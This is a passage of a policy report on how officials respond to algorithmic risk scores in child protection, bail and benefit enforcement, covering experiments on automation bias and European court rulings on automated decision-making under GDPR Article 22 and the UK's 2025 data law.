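Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in a public-sector decision in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged fictional teachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

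| Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the human expert? | Did they follow advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 people | No | Not tested |
| 904 people | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no evidence of automation bias. Their Dutch experiments compared a machine's advice with a human's, while Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator experiment compared a machine's advice with no advice, so the results don't necessarily conflict. If people followed both kinds of advice too readily, but to the same degree, the Dutch experiments would show no difference. The Dutch result is reassuring for an agency that replaces an expert's recommendations with an algorithm's, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of giving recommendations to staff who had none before.

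The last column of the table concerns selective adherence, which means following a tool's advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs about a person or group. In the experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

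This could make decisions unfair even when a tool is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends stopping payments to 100 people from the majority and 100 from a minority. If officials correct 60 of the mistakes about the majority but only 40 of those about the minority, 40 people from the majority and 60 from the minority will wrongly lose their payments, and an audit of the tool alone would not find the difference.

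The finding on selective adherence did not replicate with civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which broke shortly before the third experiment, had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may have guessed what the experiment was testing, or the earlier result may have been due to chance. The experiments therefore do not establish that officials follow advice selectively according to ethnicity.

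Some evidence suggests that officials prefer advice that agrees with them for other reasons. *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an experiment with Dutch police officers, found that they trusted an AI system's recommendations when these matched their professional judgement. This can be sensible. An officer who knows that the market is closed on Mondays should ignore a Monday warning about pickpockets there. But the same habit does harm when an officer relies on a prejudice about who steals, and she may find it hard to tell that prejudice from knowledge.

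### Better estimates and harsher decisions

A risk score can change both an official's estimate of a risk and how much weight she gives it. Suppose a caseworker thinks a request for money has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. She normally pays unless the chance is above 40%, because she does not want to leave honest people with nothing. A tool then gives her a more accurate estimate of 25%. But seeing a number for fraud and none for hardship makes her more cautious, and she now refuses anything above 20%. She therefore refuses a request she would have paid without the tool, even though her estimate has improved.

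In a 2021 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. Algorithmic risk scores improved participants' predictions but also changed how they weighed risk. In the pretrial task, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more averse to risk and gave out 8.3% less aid.

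*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a score can undermine a policy's goals even while predictions improve. However, the participants were not judges or loan officers, and a professional applying a legal test may be less likely to forget the other considerations. Still, most enforcement tools score only the chance of a violation, so the same imbalance could arise wherever an official must also consider the harm that scrutiny or a sanction would do.

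### Military cadets, recruiters and bankers

Professional training might protect people from automation bias. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

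In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people made this error when the AI was wrong, because they include trials in which it was right. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

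Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the gap but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against the public's 52%. The gap persisted after an adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. People had also become much more familiar with AI in the three years between the surveys.

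The figures may understate how often people would follow a wrong flag. All participants in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so they already had a view to defend. An official with a worklist sees the flag first.

As in the Netherlands, neither the cadets nor the public treated advice from an AI very differently from advice from a person. But the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while this description made little difference to the public. Accurate information about a tool's performance may therefore help, at least for people who know how to use that information.

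The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, studied decisions closer to those of a public agency. In an experiment published in 2025, about 1,400 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were just as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

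That is disappointing but not very surprising, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many cases. A banker who sees one refusal at a time may find nothing odd about any of them. She would have to compare perhaps hundreds of applications to see that the system treated similar people differently. An official who reviews flags one by one has the same difficulty.

### When people resist good advice

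Officials can also trust a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Lee and colleagues explain that early experiments found this reluctance among people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes, even if it still outperformed the available humans. Other experiments found algorithm appreciation, in which lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person.

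These results are compatible, because someone who knows little about a task and has never seen the machine fail has good reason to defer to it, while an expert who remembers it making a bad mistake has reason to resist. Timing also matters, and experiments that reveal the machine's answer only after people have given their own have often found that people ignore useful advice. In the cadet experiment, both groups kept their first answer despite correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials. This is a crude measure of aversion, because some participants may simply have been confident in their answer without particularly distrusting the AI.

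Whether resistance to an algorithm does harm depends on which recommendations people resist. An official who rejects half her flags might be dropping only the false ones. However, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

Officials also discover a tool's false flags, each of which may waste an inspector's afternoon, but they never hear about the violators it ranked too low. This could make them sceptical of the tool's flags without giving them any reason to doubt it when it does not flag someone. An agency would then have both algorithm aversion and errors of omission, though no experiment described here tests this directly.

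### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most enforcement staff work with a less reliable tool than the students did. The flight aid was right 88 times out of 100, while about four in five of DWP's benefit reviews find nothing wrong. An agent who has closed a long run of reviews without finding an error may stop expecting errors and miss the next one. The experiments are probably a better guide to tools that staff seldom see fail, perhaps because nobody checks the results afterwards.

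The experiments also lack caseloads and supervision. A student who checks every gauge may track the target less well, but she has no claimants waiting and no manager counting her completed cases. Supervision could make real officials more careful than the students, or just more inclined to agree with the tool, so it is hard to say which way its absence distorts the results.

Experiments also tend to remove local knowledge. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that experiments simplify the information real judges face. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that the data do not record, but fatigue or a defendant's manner may also mislead her. Participants who all read the same short summary lack both the extra knowledge that might help them correct the tool and the distractions that might mislead them.

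The consequences in these experiments are small too. The students in the simulator earned course credit, and the cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. Their decisions could not cost anyone a home, and they did not have to defend them to claimants. Officials do make decisions with real consequences, and Snow found through interviews, reported in *From Satisficing to Artificing*, that most of them combined the tool with their own judgement and rarely deferred to it. But the pilots also described themselves as more careful than they had just been, so it would be unwise to rely on self-reports alone.

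In an experiment with real decisions, Lee and colleagues randomly varied the score that admissions officers at a selective American university saw beside each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle. The scores came from two models that had similar accuracy but put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

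The university did not use the score as a cut-off, and the officers had essays and references to read. An inspector choosing among hundreds of unopened files may have little information besides the score. The experiment also compared one score with another, so it cannot show how the officers would have decided with no score.

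## What happened when agencies gave officials risk scores

Researchers have probably learned more from child protection than from any other field about how officials use risk scores in real enforcement decisions. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, an official decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In several American counties, that official sees a risk score. If the official misses a real case, the child can be hurt again, and a needless investigation puts innocent parents through questioning and the fear of losing their child.

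### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate calls that allege legally defined abuse. Most calls allege neglect instead, and the county's call screeners choose which of these to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's database, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked.

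De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the original version scored a call:

1. The software collected records on the children and adults connected with the call, including past child welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and mental health.
2. One model estimated each child's chance of removal from home, and another estimated the chance of a further call about the child.
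3. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screener saw one number, the highest that any child on the call had received from either model.

If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". The screener could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. A displayed score of 20 did not always trigger this rule, because it might have come from the model that predicted future calls rather than removals. Because the tool used the highest score among the children, a family with four children had more chances of a high score than a family with one.

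The tool changed which families the county investigated but not how many. Screeners investigated about 45% of the calls they had a choice about before and after the tool's launch. Among families whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For a time after the launch, some scores were wrong because the software's database queries sometimes returned a zero when the family did have a record. A parent with a long history could therefore look like one with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores, compared them with the ones screeners had seen, and found that most of those were right or nearly right.

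Screeners did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Some families should have had the mandatory label, but their displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Screeners investigated them about as often as families who had the label.

Screeners were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The label may not have caused all the investigations of mislabelled families. Most errors were small, so many of these families were probably just below the cut-off, and screeners might have investigated them anyway. But the rule did make these errors harder to correct, because a screener needed a supervisor's approval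 to dismiss a labelled call, whereas she could investigate a low-scoring family without approval.

The recalculated scores are an imperfect check on the original ones because records change as a case develops. For example, the county may identify a different adult as the suspected abuser, and it may learn this only because it investigated. Some of the scores that looked too low may therefore have been reasonable at the time of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes mattered less than the false zeros. That seems likely, but it is still uncertain how successful the screeners were.

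The screeners had heard the call, and they could look up the correct records even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired after the tool's launch would be as good at correcting its mistakes.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Over half of the calls in Allegheny involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the comparison with corrected data that the county sent later. In the simulation, every child the tool rates as high-risk is investigated.

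| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

They concluded that the screeners had reduced the tool's racial disparities. They had originally found the tool alone more accurate than screeners using it, by 51.0% to 46.5%, but with the new data the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners. They no longer think the data can show which is more accurate.

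Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. The simulated tool also selects 58% of all children for investigation, far more than the screeners did, and a stricter cut-off might narrow the gap. The mandatory label allows a rough check of this, because it applied to only 26% of all children. The rates were 32.5% for Black children and 20.8% for white children, a gap of 11.7 points. So even if the tool had selected no more children than the screeners did, its gap would probably have been wider than theirs.

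Rittenhouse and colleagues studied whether the tool led screeners to treat Black and white families more equally. Using calls from 2010 to 2020, they found that screeners without the tool were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call about a Black child than one about a white child, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half. Differences in risk do not seem to explain most of the original 11-point gap, which they estimate was still 8.8 to 10.5 points between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

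Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, so a replication by an independent team would be useful. The table above shows a much smaller change, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but it covers fewer years and counts children instead of calls.

The tool probably narrowed the screeners' gap, despite having such a wide gap of its own, because the mandatory label made investigation the default. For example, if screeners had been investigating 65% of high-risk Black families and 50% of high-risk white families, and the label raised both figures to 75%, the gap between high-risk families would disappear, even though more Black families had the label. The fall in the gap was concentrated among high-risk calls, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the label raised the investigation rate slightly more for white children.

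The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less than they seem to. Screeners with the tool were probably better for Black families than full automation would have been, and may well have been fairer than screeners without it.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised which families' risk scores social workers could see. This avoided mistaking other changes for the tool's effects, as a comparison of decisions before and after a launch can. The trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported during the trial, the software randomly assigned it to have its score shown or hidden, and it kept that assignment if it was reported again.

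Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning and had to agree on whether to investigate each family. After someone read the allegation aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family's risk score. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and predicted how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. It was based on the family's history and didn't take the new allegation into account. Teams didn't have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

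To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which include children who were never investigated. They combined six kinds of visit, such as urgent admissions, injuries and exposure to drugs, into a harm index.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
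| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60% fewer) | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The value for the harm index is only just below that. The study's researchers had chosen the index's six parts in advance, but not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. All six parts fell, but none had a *p*-value below 0.05 on its own. For injuries, the data are consistent with anything from about 71 fewer admissions per 1,000 children to 3 more. The score probably did reduce harm, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

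The total number of investigations did not rise, so the improvement seems to have come from better choices about which families to investigate. But the teams did not choose the families with the highest scores. A family's chance of an investigation was about the same at every score, whether or not the team could see the score.

Teams that saw risk scores seem to have become better at telling apart families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Among children the teams chose not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score also came to less harm later, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

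Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history quickly, leaving workers more time to think about what had changed. A team that saw a score of 19 might have asked whether the new allegation added anything to a long record. The teams' notes partly support this explanation, since teams with a score mentioned family structure and the timing of events more often, by about four percentage points each. The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the notes vary in quality and the changes in wording are small, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that harm fell.

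The results on race are weaker still. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap disappeared when teams could see the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. An earlier draft reported a highly statistically significant reduction in health disparities between groups. The researchers later traced that result to a problem with a software command, and the corrected reduction is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

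They also simulated a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams with the tool did better than this rule at preventing harm, even under assumptions that favoured the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without a score. The trial therefore gives a reason to keep people in charge, but it does not establish that they protect children better than the algorithm alone would.

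In a second trial, officials responded more directly to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer attention. When supervisors had the score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for the others. The researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened. There were also fewer later reports of maltreatment, which is encouraging, though people may be less likely to report a family after the child has left home.

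Average effects elsewhere look small. Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that using such tools during investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment cases by around 1%.

### What caseworkers said about the scores

Researchers usually see the decision but not the conversation that led to it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment, some with access to a risk score from 1 to 20. They looked at the score only after reading the family's history and the new report and reaching a first view.

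When an extreme score matched their view, the caseworkers took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle frustrating. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores "useless". When a score conflicted with their view, they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. A high score might reflect old problems that the agency had already investigated, and a low one might mean only that the family had no history. They also knew things that were not in the model's data, such as which parent had custody and whether the person making the report had a motive to lie.

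Caseworkers often had good reasons for questioning a score that disagreed with them, because the model did not use the new report. But they never questioned a score that agreed with them, although it could be wrong in the same ways. Some also guessed incorrectly what data the model used. For example, they assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, when the model did not use criminal records.

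The score changed the final decision in only two cases. In one, the team took an unexplained injury more seriously because of a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about not responding further to a sexual abuse allegation. Both changes led to more intervention. This may reflect a fear of missing a child in danger, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern. Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions.

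The scale itself may have caused some of the trouble. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, and a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen showed these percentages, but workers there and in Douglas County discussed only the number out of 20. Someone who hears only "15 out of 20" could take it to mean a 75% chance of removal.

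The transcripts can be reconciled with the trial, in which a similar tool apparently reduced harm. The trial did not find that workers followed the score either. The tool's benefit seems to have come from subtler changes in what they discussed, which might not show up in 207 reports. The teams in the trial also saw the score before they deliberated, while those in Douglas County had already formed a view, and laboratory experiments have often found that people ignore advice at that point. The recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when caseworkers knew little about how it worked.

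### Judges and bail in Kentucky

Kentucky gave its judges both a risk score and a recommended decision. A bail reform made lenient terms the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, and judges could override it. Bail judges decide whether to release people the police have already arrested, not whom to investigate, so the case is only partly comparable to enforcement, but it is useful evidence about defaults.

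The economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default to set harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, according to Lee and colleagues. The reform therefore increased the racial gap in detention. The gap also grew because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' account of the same research.

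The second cause can produce a gap even if no judge treats two defendants differently. Imagine two counties with these low-risk defendants:

| County | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released under the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 100 | 80% |
| Second | 300 | 700 | 50% |

Across the two counties, judges release about 73% of white defendants and 54% of Black defendants, although each county treats both groups alike. A state that checked only for bias within each courtroom would miss this gap. It would have to compare the counties and find out why one follows the recommendations less often.

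The effects of a score can also fade. Eiermann and colleagues cite the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's work among studies in which risk tools had smaller effects than expected or only brief ones. Lee and colleagues describe fading more clearly in their account of Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges there gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but used the scores less over time. They were also lenient to young defendants with high scores, which was not necessarily a mistake, since youth can make someone both more likely to reoffend and less blameworthy.

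The tool did not improve public safety as its designers had hoped. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that there is little evidence on when judges' overrides improve decisions. An agency that measures a tool's effect in its first six months may overestimate its long-term value.

### When officials follow a score and when they resist it

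The studies are easier to reconcile when one compares the conditions in which officials worked:

| Setting | What officials had besides the score | Default | How they used the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny | The call and the family's records | Investigate if the removal score was 18 or more | Caught many scores that were too low, but often acted on mistaken labels |
| Colorado trial | The allegation and the family's records | None | Did not follow it more closely, but chose better |
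| Douglas County | The report and the family's records | None | Changed two decisions |
| Kentucky | The details of the case | Lenient terms for low and moderate scores | Overrode the default unevenly |

Accurate information from outside the tool seems to matter most for spotting wrong scores. An Allegheny screener could notice that a score was too low because she had heard the caller describe the problem. If she had seen only a name and a score, she would have had no reason to doubt the score. A display that repeated the false zeros as "facts about the family" would have made the mistake even harder to spot.

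Officials also need time to use what they know. The teams in Douglas County spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about four and a half on the new allegation. That is short, but several people were considering the same family. None of these studies tested how one official would do with two minutes per report.

A default appears to change decisions more reliably than a score alone. In Allegheny, investigations rose where the tool recommended one and refusing required approval, while the Colorado teams, who had no default, did not follow high scores more closely. Northampton is a partial exception, because the score raised placements there even though supervisors kept their discretion. A default can make decisions more consistent, as it apparently did in Allegheny, but it can also introduce the tool's mistakes. Kentucky's judges could still depart from their default selectively.

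The last condition is whether officials see the cases that the tool did not flag. Allegheny's screeners handled calls with low scores as well as high ones. If the county had sent them only calls with a displayed score of 16 or more, they would never have seen the families whose scores wrongly appeared as 11 to 15, whom they chose to investigate almost 60% of the time. Caseworkers who get their cases from IPIC are in much the same position as the screeners would have been under that rule.

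These explanations fit the evidence, but the researchers did not vary the conditions one at a time. The places also differed in staff, training and the decisions officials had to make. The four conditions are worth testing, but an agency should not treat them as a formula for good oversight.

### The missing evidence on tax, benefits and immigration

Eiermann and colleagues note that research on how officials respond to risk scores is sparse and mostly concerns police and courts. There is very little comparable evidence for tax, benefit or immigration enforcement. DWP tests its advances model by comparing the requests the model selects with a control group, but this doesn't show what caseworkers do with a flag. The Home Office has not published how often caseworkers reject IPIC's recommendations or how often they are right to do so.

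The results from child protection may not apply to tax and benefit enforcement. A social worker who dismisses a warning may later learn that a child has died, but a tax auditor who misses an error will probably never hear of it. An audit also rarely helps the taxpayer in the way that an investigation may help a child. And many tax and benefit officials work alone, without colleagues who can question a hasty decision.

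An agency could find out with a trial much like the one in Colorado. A tax office, for example, could show auditors the risk scores for a random half of their returns and hide the scores for the rest. Measuring the results would be harder than in child protection. Grimon and Mills had hospital records even for children whom nobody investigated, but a tax office learns whether a return was wrong only by auditing it, a problem known as selective labels. It would therefore also have to audit a random sample of the returns that its auditors had not selected.

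## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Europe's strictest rules on automation apply only to decisions that software makes without real human input, so an agency can usually avoid them by giving an official the last word. An agency that promises an official will always make the decision is therefore also claiming that these rules do not apply. But some officials follow a tool's recommendation without looking much further, and courts and regulators have had to work out whether the recommendation then counts as the decision.

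### Article 22 in three steps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on the use of personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A tax office or benefit agency will normally need the legal authorisation, because it has no contract with the people it checks and they cannot freely refuse consent.

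Article 22 applies only if the answer to three questions is yes, and a selection tool can escape at each of them:

| Question | How a selection tool can escape |
|---|---|
| Is there a decision about a person? | The tool only puts cases in order, and the decision comes later |
| Is it based solely on automated processing? | An official looks at the case before acting |
| Does it have a legal or similarly significant effect? | The tool leads only to a check, which may find nothing wrong |

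The GDPR protects people, so it mostly does not cover software that picks which companies to inspect. Police and prosecutors who use data to fight crime come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule for decisions with adverse effects.

On the second question, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require more than a person's presence. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Privacy International cites a 2023 judgment of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its risk team investigated after the software raised a signal. The court called the team's involvement little more than a "symbolic act". It found that the team had not examined all the relevant information or given drivers a chance to respond, and that Uber had not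 shown its reviewers knew enough to do the job.

The answers can also depend on which step counts as the decision. DWP's model for benefit advances holds up a flagged request until a caseworker responds. A caseworker decides whether to pay, but the software holds the money back in the meantime without human involvement. If that hold counts as the decision, it is still unclear whether the delay, usually a day, significantly affects someone who asked for an advance because they needed the money urgently.

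The law distinguishes sharply between full and partial automation, but many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) makes this point in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explaining that people may blindly follow a computer's advice or use it to reduce their own responsibility.

### The SCHUFA ruling

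In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made it harder for organisations that produce automated scores to avoid the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but not the details. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

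The court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract with someone. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore significantly affected the person, even though a bank formally turned her down.

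The judges were worried about a gap in protection. SCHUFA said it had made no decision, but it was the only organisation that could explain the score behind the bank's refusal. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not have used Article 22 or the linked right to an explanation against SCHUFA.

That right became clearer in February 2025, when the same court ruled in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet. A person subject to an automated decision can ask for a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that produced the result. Much of Article 22's practical value to someone an agency has flagged would be that she could find out why the software selected her. The right has limits, and an agency could still argue that a full explanation would help people evade its checks.

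### Does the ruling reach enforcement flags?

The case for applying SCHUFA to enforcement starts from the same gap. The caseworkers who handle DWP's flagged advances do not see the risk score, so they could not explain it to a claimant. The analysts who built the model could explain it, but they would say that caseworkers make the decisions. The GDPR's preamble also supports applying the ruling, because it gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of automated decision-making that a law may authorise, which suggests that the output of such tools can count as a decision.

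On the other hand, a poor SCHUFA score nearly always led to a refusal, whereas most flags don't lead to a penalty. About four in five of DWP's benefit reviews find nothing wrong, so the agents who close them can hardly be drawing strongly on the flag when they decide what to pay. Enforcement also usually involves only one organisation. A taxpayer can ask the tax office for the data it holds about her, while the woman in the SCHUFA case was caught between two companies. And if every selection counted as a decision, an agency might need specific legislation for each risk model it used, including those that lead at most to a phone call.

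Whether a flag counts as an automated decision depends largely on what happens right after it. If an agency flags 1,000 people and its officials go on to penalise 950 of them, the flag looks a lot like a SCHUFA score, but if they penalise only 200, it doesn't, at least as far as the penalty is concerned. If the software also suspends all 1,000 people's payments on the day of the flag, careful review by officials afterwards doesn't change how the suspensions were decided. The same tool may therefore make 1,000 automated decisions about suspensions and none about penalties.

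Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public agency, the employment service. The service had planned to sort jobseekers into groups by their calculated chances of finding work and give each group different kinds of help. The court said the calculation could be an automated decision if the sorting depended heavily on it, even though counsellors had the final say. It sent the case back to a lower court.

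On this reasoning, an agency's override rate becomes legal evidence. A rate as low as the 0.58% in Poland's job centres would suggest that the computer was making the decisions, but officials who checked every case and found the computer right would produce a similar rate.

### Passenger data and the review of each match

The passenger-data ruling of June 2022 is more specific about what a human check must involve. Airlines must give European authorities their passengers' booking details, which software compares with watchlists and with preset criteria for spotting people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme as a violation of privacy. The EU directive that set up the scheme already required staff to review every match individually before passing it on.

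The EU Court of Justice upheld the scheme, but only by interpreting it narrowly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected the match for at least five out of every six people the software identified. Reviewers therefore accepted at most about 17% of matches, slightly below the 20% hit rate of DWP's reviews, although the 17% measures how often reviewers accepted a match, not how often the passenger had done something wrong.

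With so many false matches, the court considered the review essential and set conditions for it:

- Staff must have clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match is sound and free of discrimination.
- They must keep records of the review, so that others can check its lawfulness later.
- Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.
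- The software cannot be a self-learning system that changes its own criteria without human involvement.

The last condition follows from the others. If nobody can tell why the software matched a passenger, a reviewer cannot properly test the match, and the passenger cannot properly challenge it in court.

These conditions apply to passenger data, so they do not bind a tax office when it picks returns for audit. But the court based them partly on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies much more widely, so lawyers can reasonably argue that other mass screening should meet a similar standard. DWP's review agents and IPIC's caseworkers do look at cases individually, but it is unclear whether they have objective criteria for doubting the selection itself, and DWP's preview of a claim does not include questioning the selection.

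### The effect of a risk report

The Dutch SyRI judgment bears mainly on the third question, whether a flag is significant enough. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined records from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The software looked for combinations of data that matched a risk model, and government analysts examined the results. The outcome was a risk report, which meant that someone was worth investigating, not that they had done anything wrong.

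In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that a risk report had no legal effect of its own but did significantly affect the private life of the person it concerned. The government could keep a report for up to two years and share it with the participating bodies, and police and prosecutors could also obtain it. The person was not automatically told about the report. A flag can therefore have a significant effect before anyone opens an investigation.

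The court did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. It struck down the legislation because the system was too opaque and too hard to check for its intrusion into private life to be justified under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

A lawyer could combine SyRI with SCHUFA to argue that a flag is both a decision and a significant one. The argument would be fairly strong against a report that several agencies share and keep for years. It would be weaker against a tax office that flags a return, asks for one receipt and deletes the flag. SyRI is also a district court judgment, so it carries limited weight outside the Netherlands, and the court did not have to settle what counts as automated under Article 22.

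### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it, because the EU court decided the case after Brexit.

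Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). So the more a decision relies on a risk score, the harder it should be to call the human involvement meaningful. A parallel test for police and other law enforcement bodies covers only decisions with adverse effects.

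An agency may now make a significant automated decision more freely, provided it tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The older, stricter rules still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity. This is a large exception for enforcement, because a tool that uses information about someone's illness to protect her may fall under the stricter rules because it does so.

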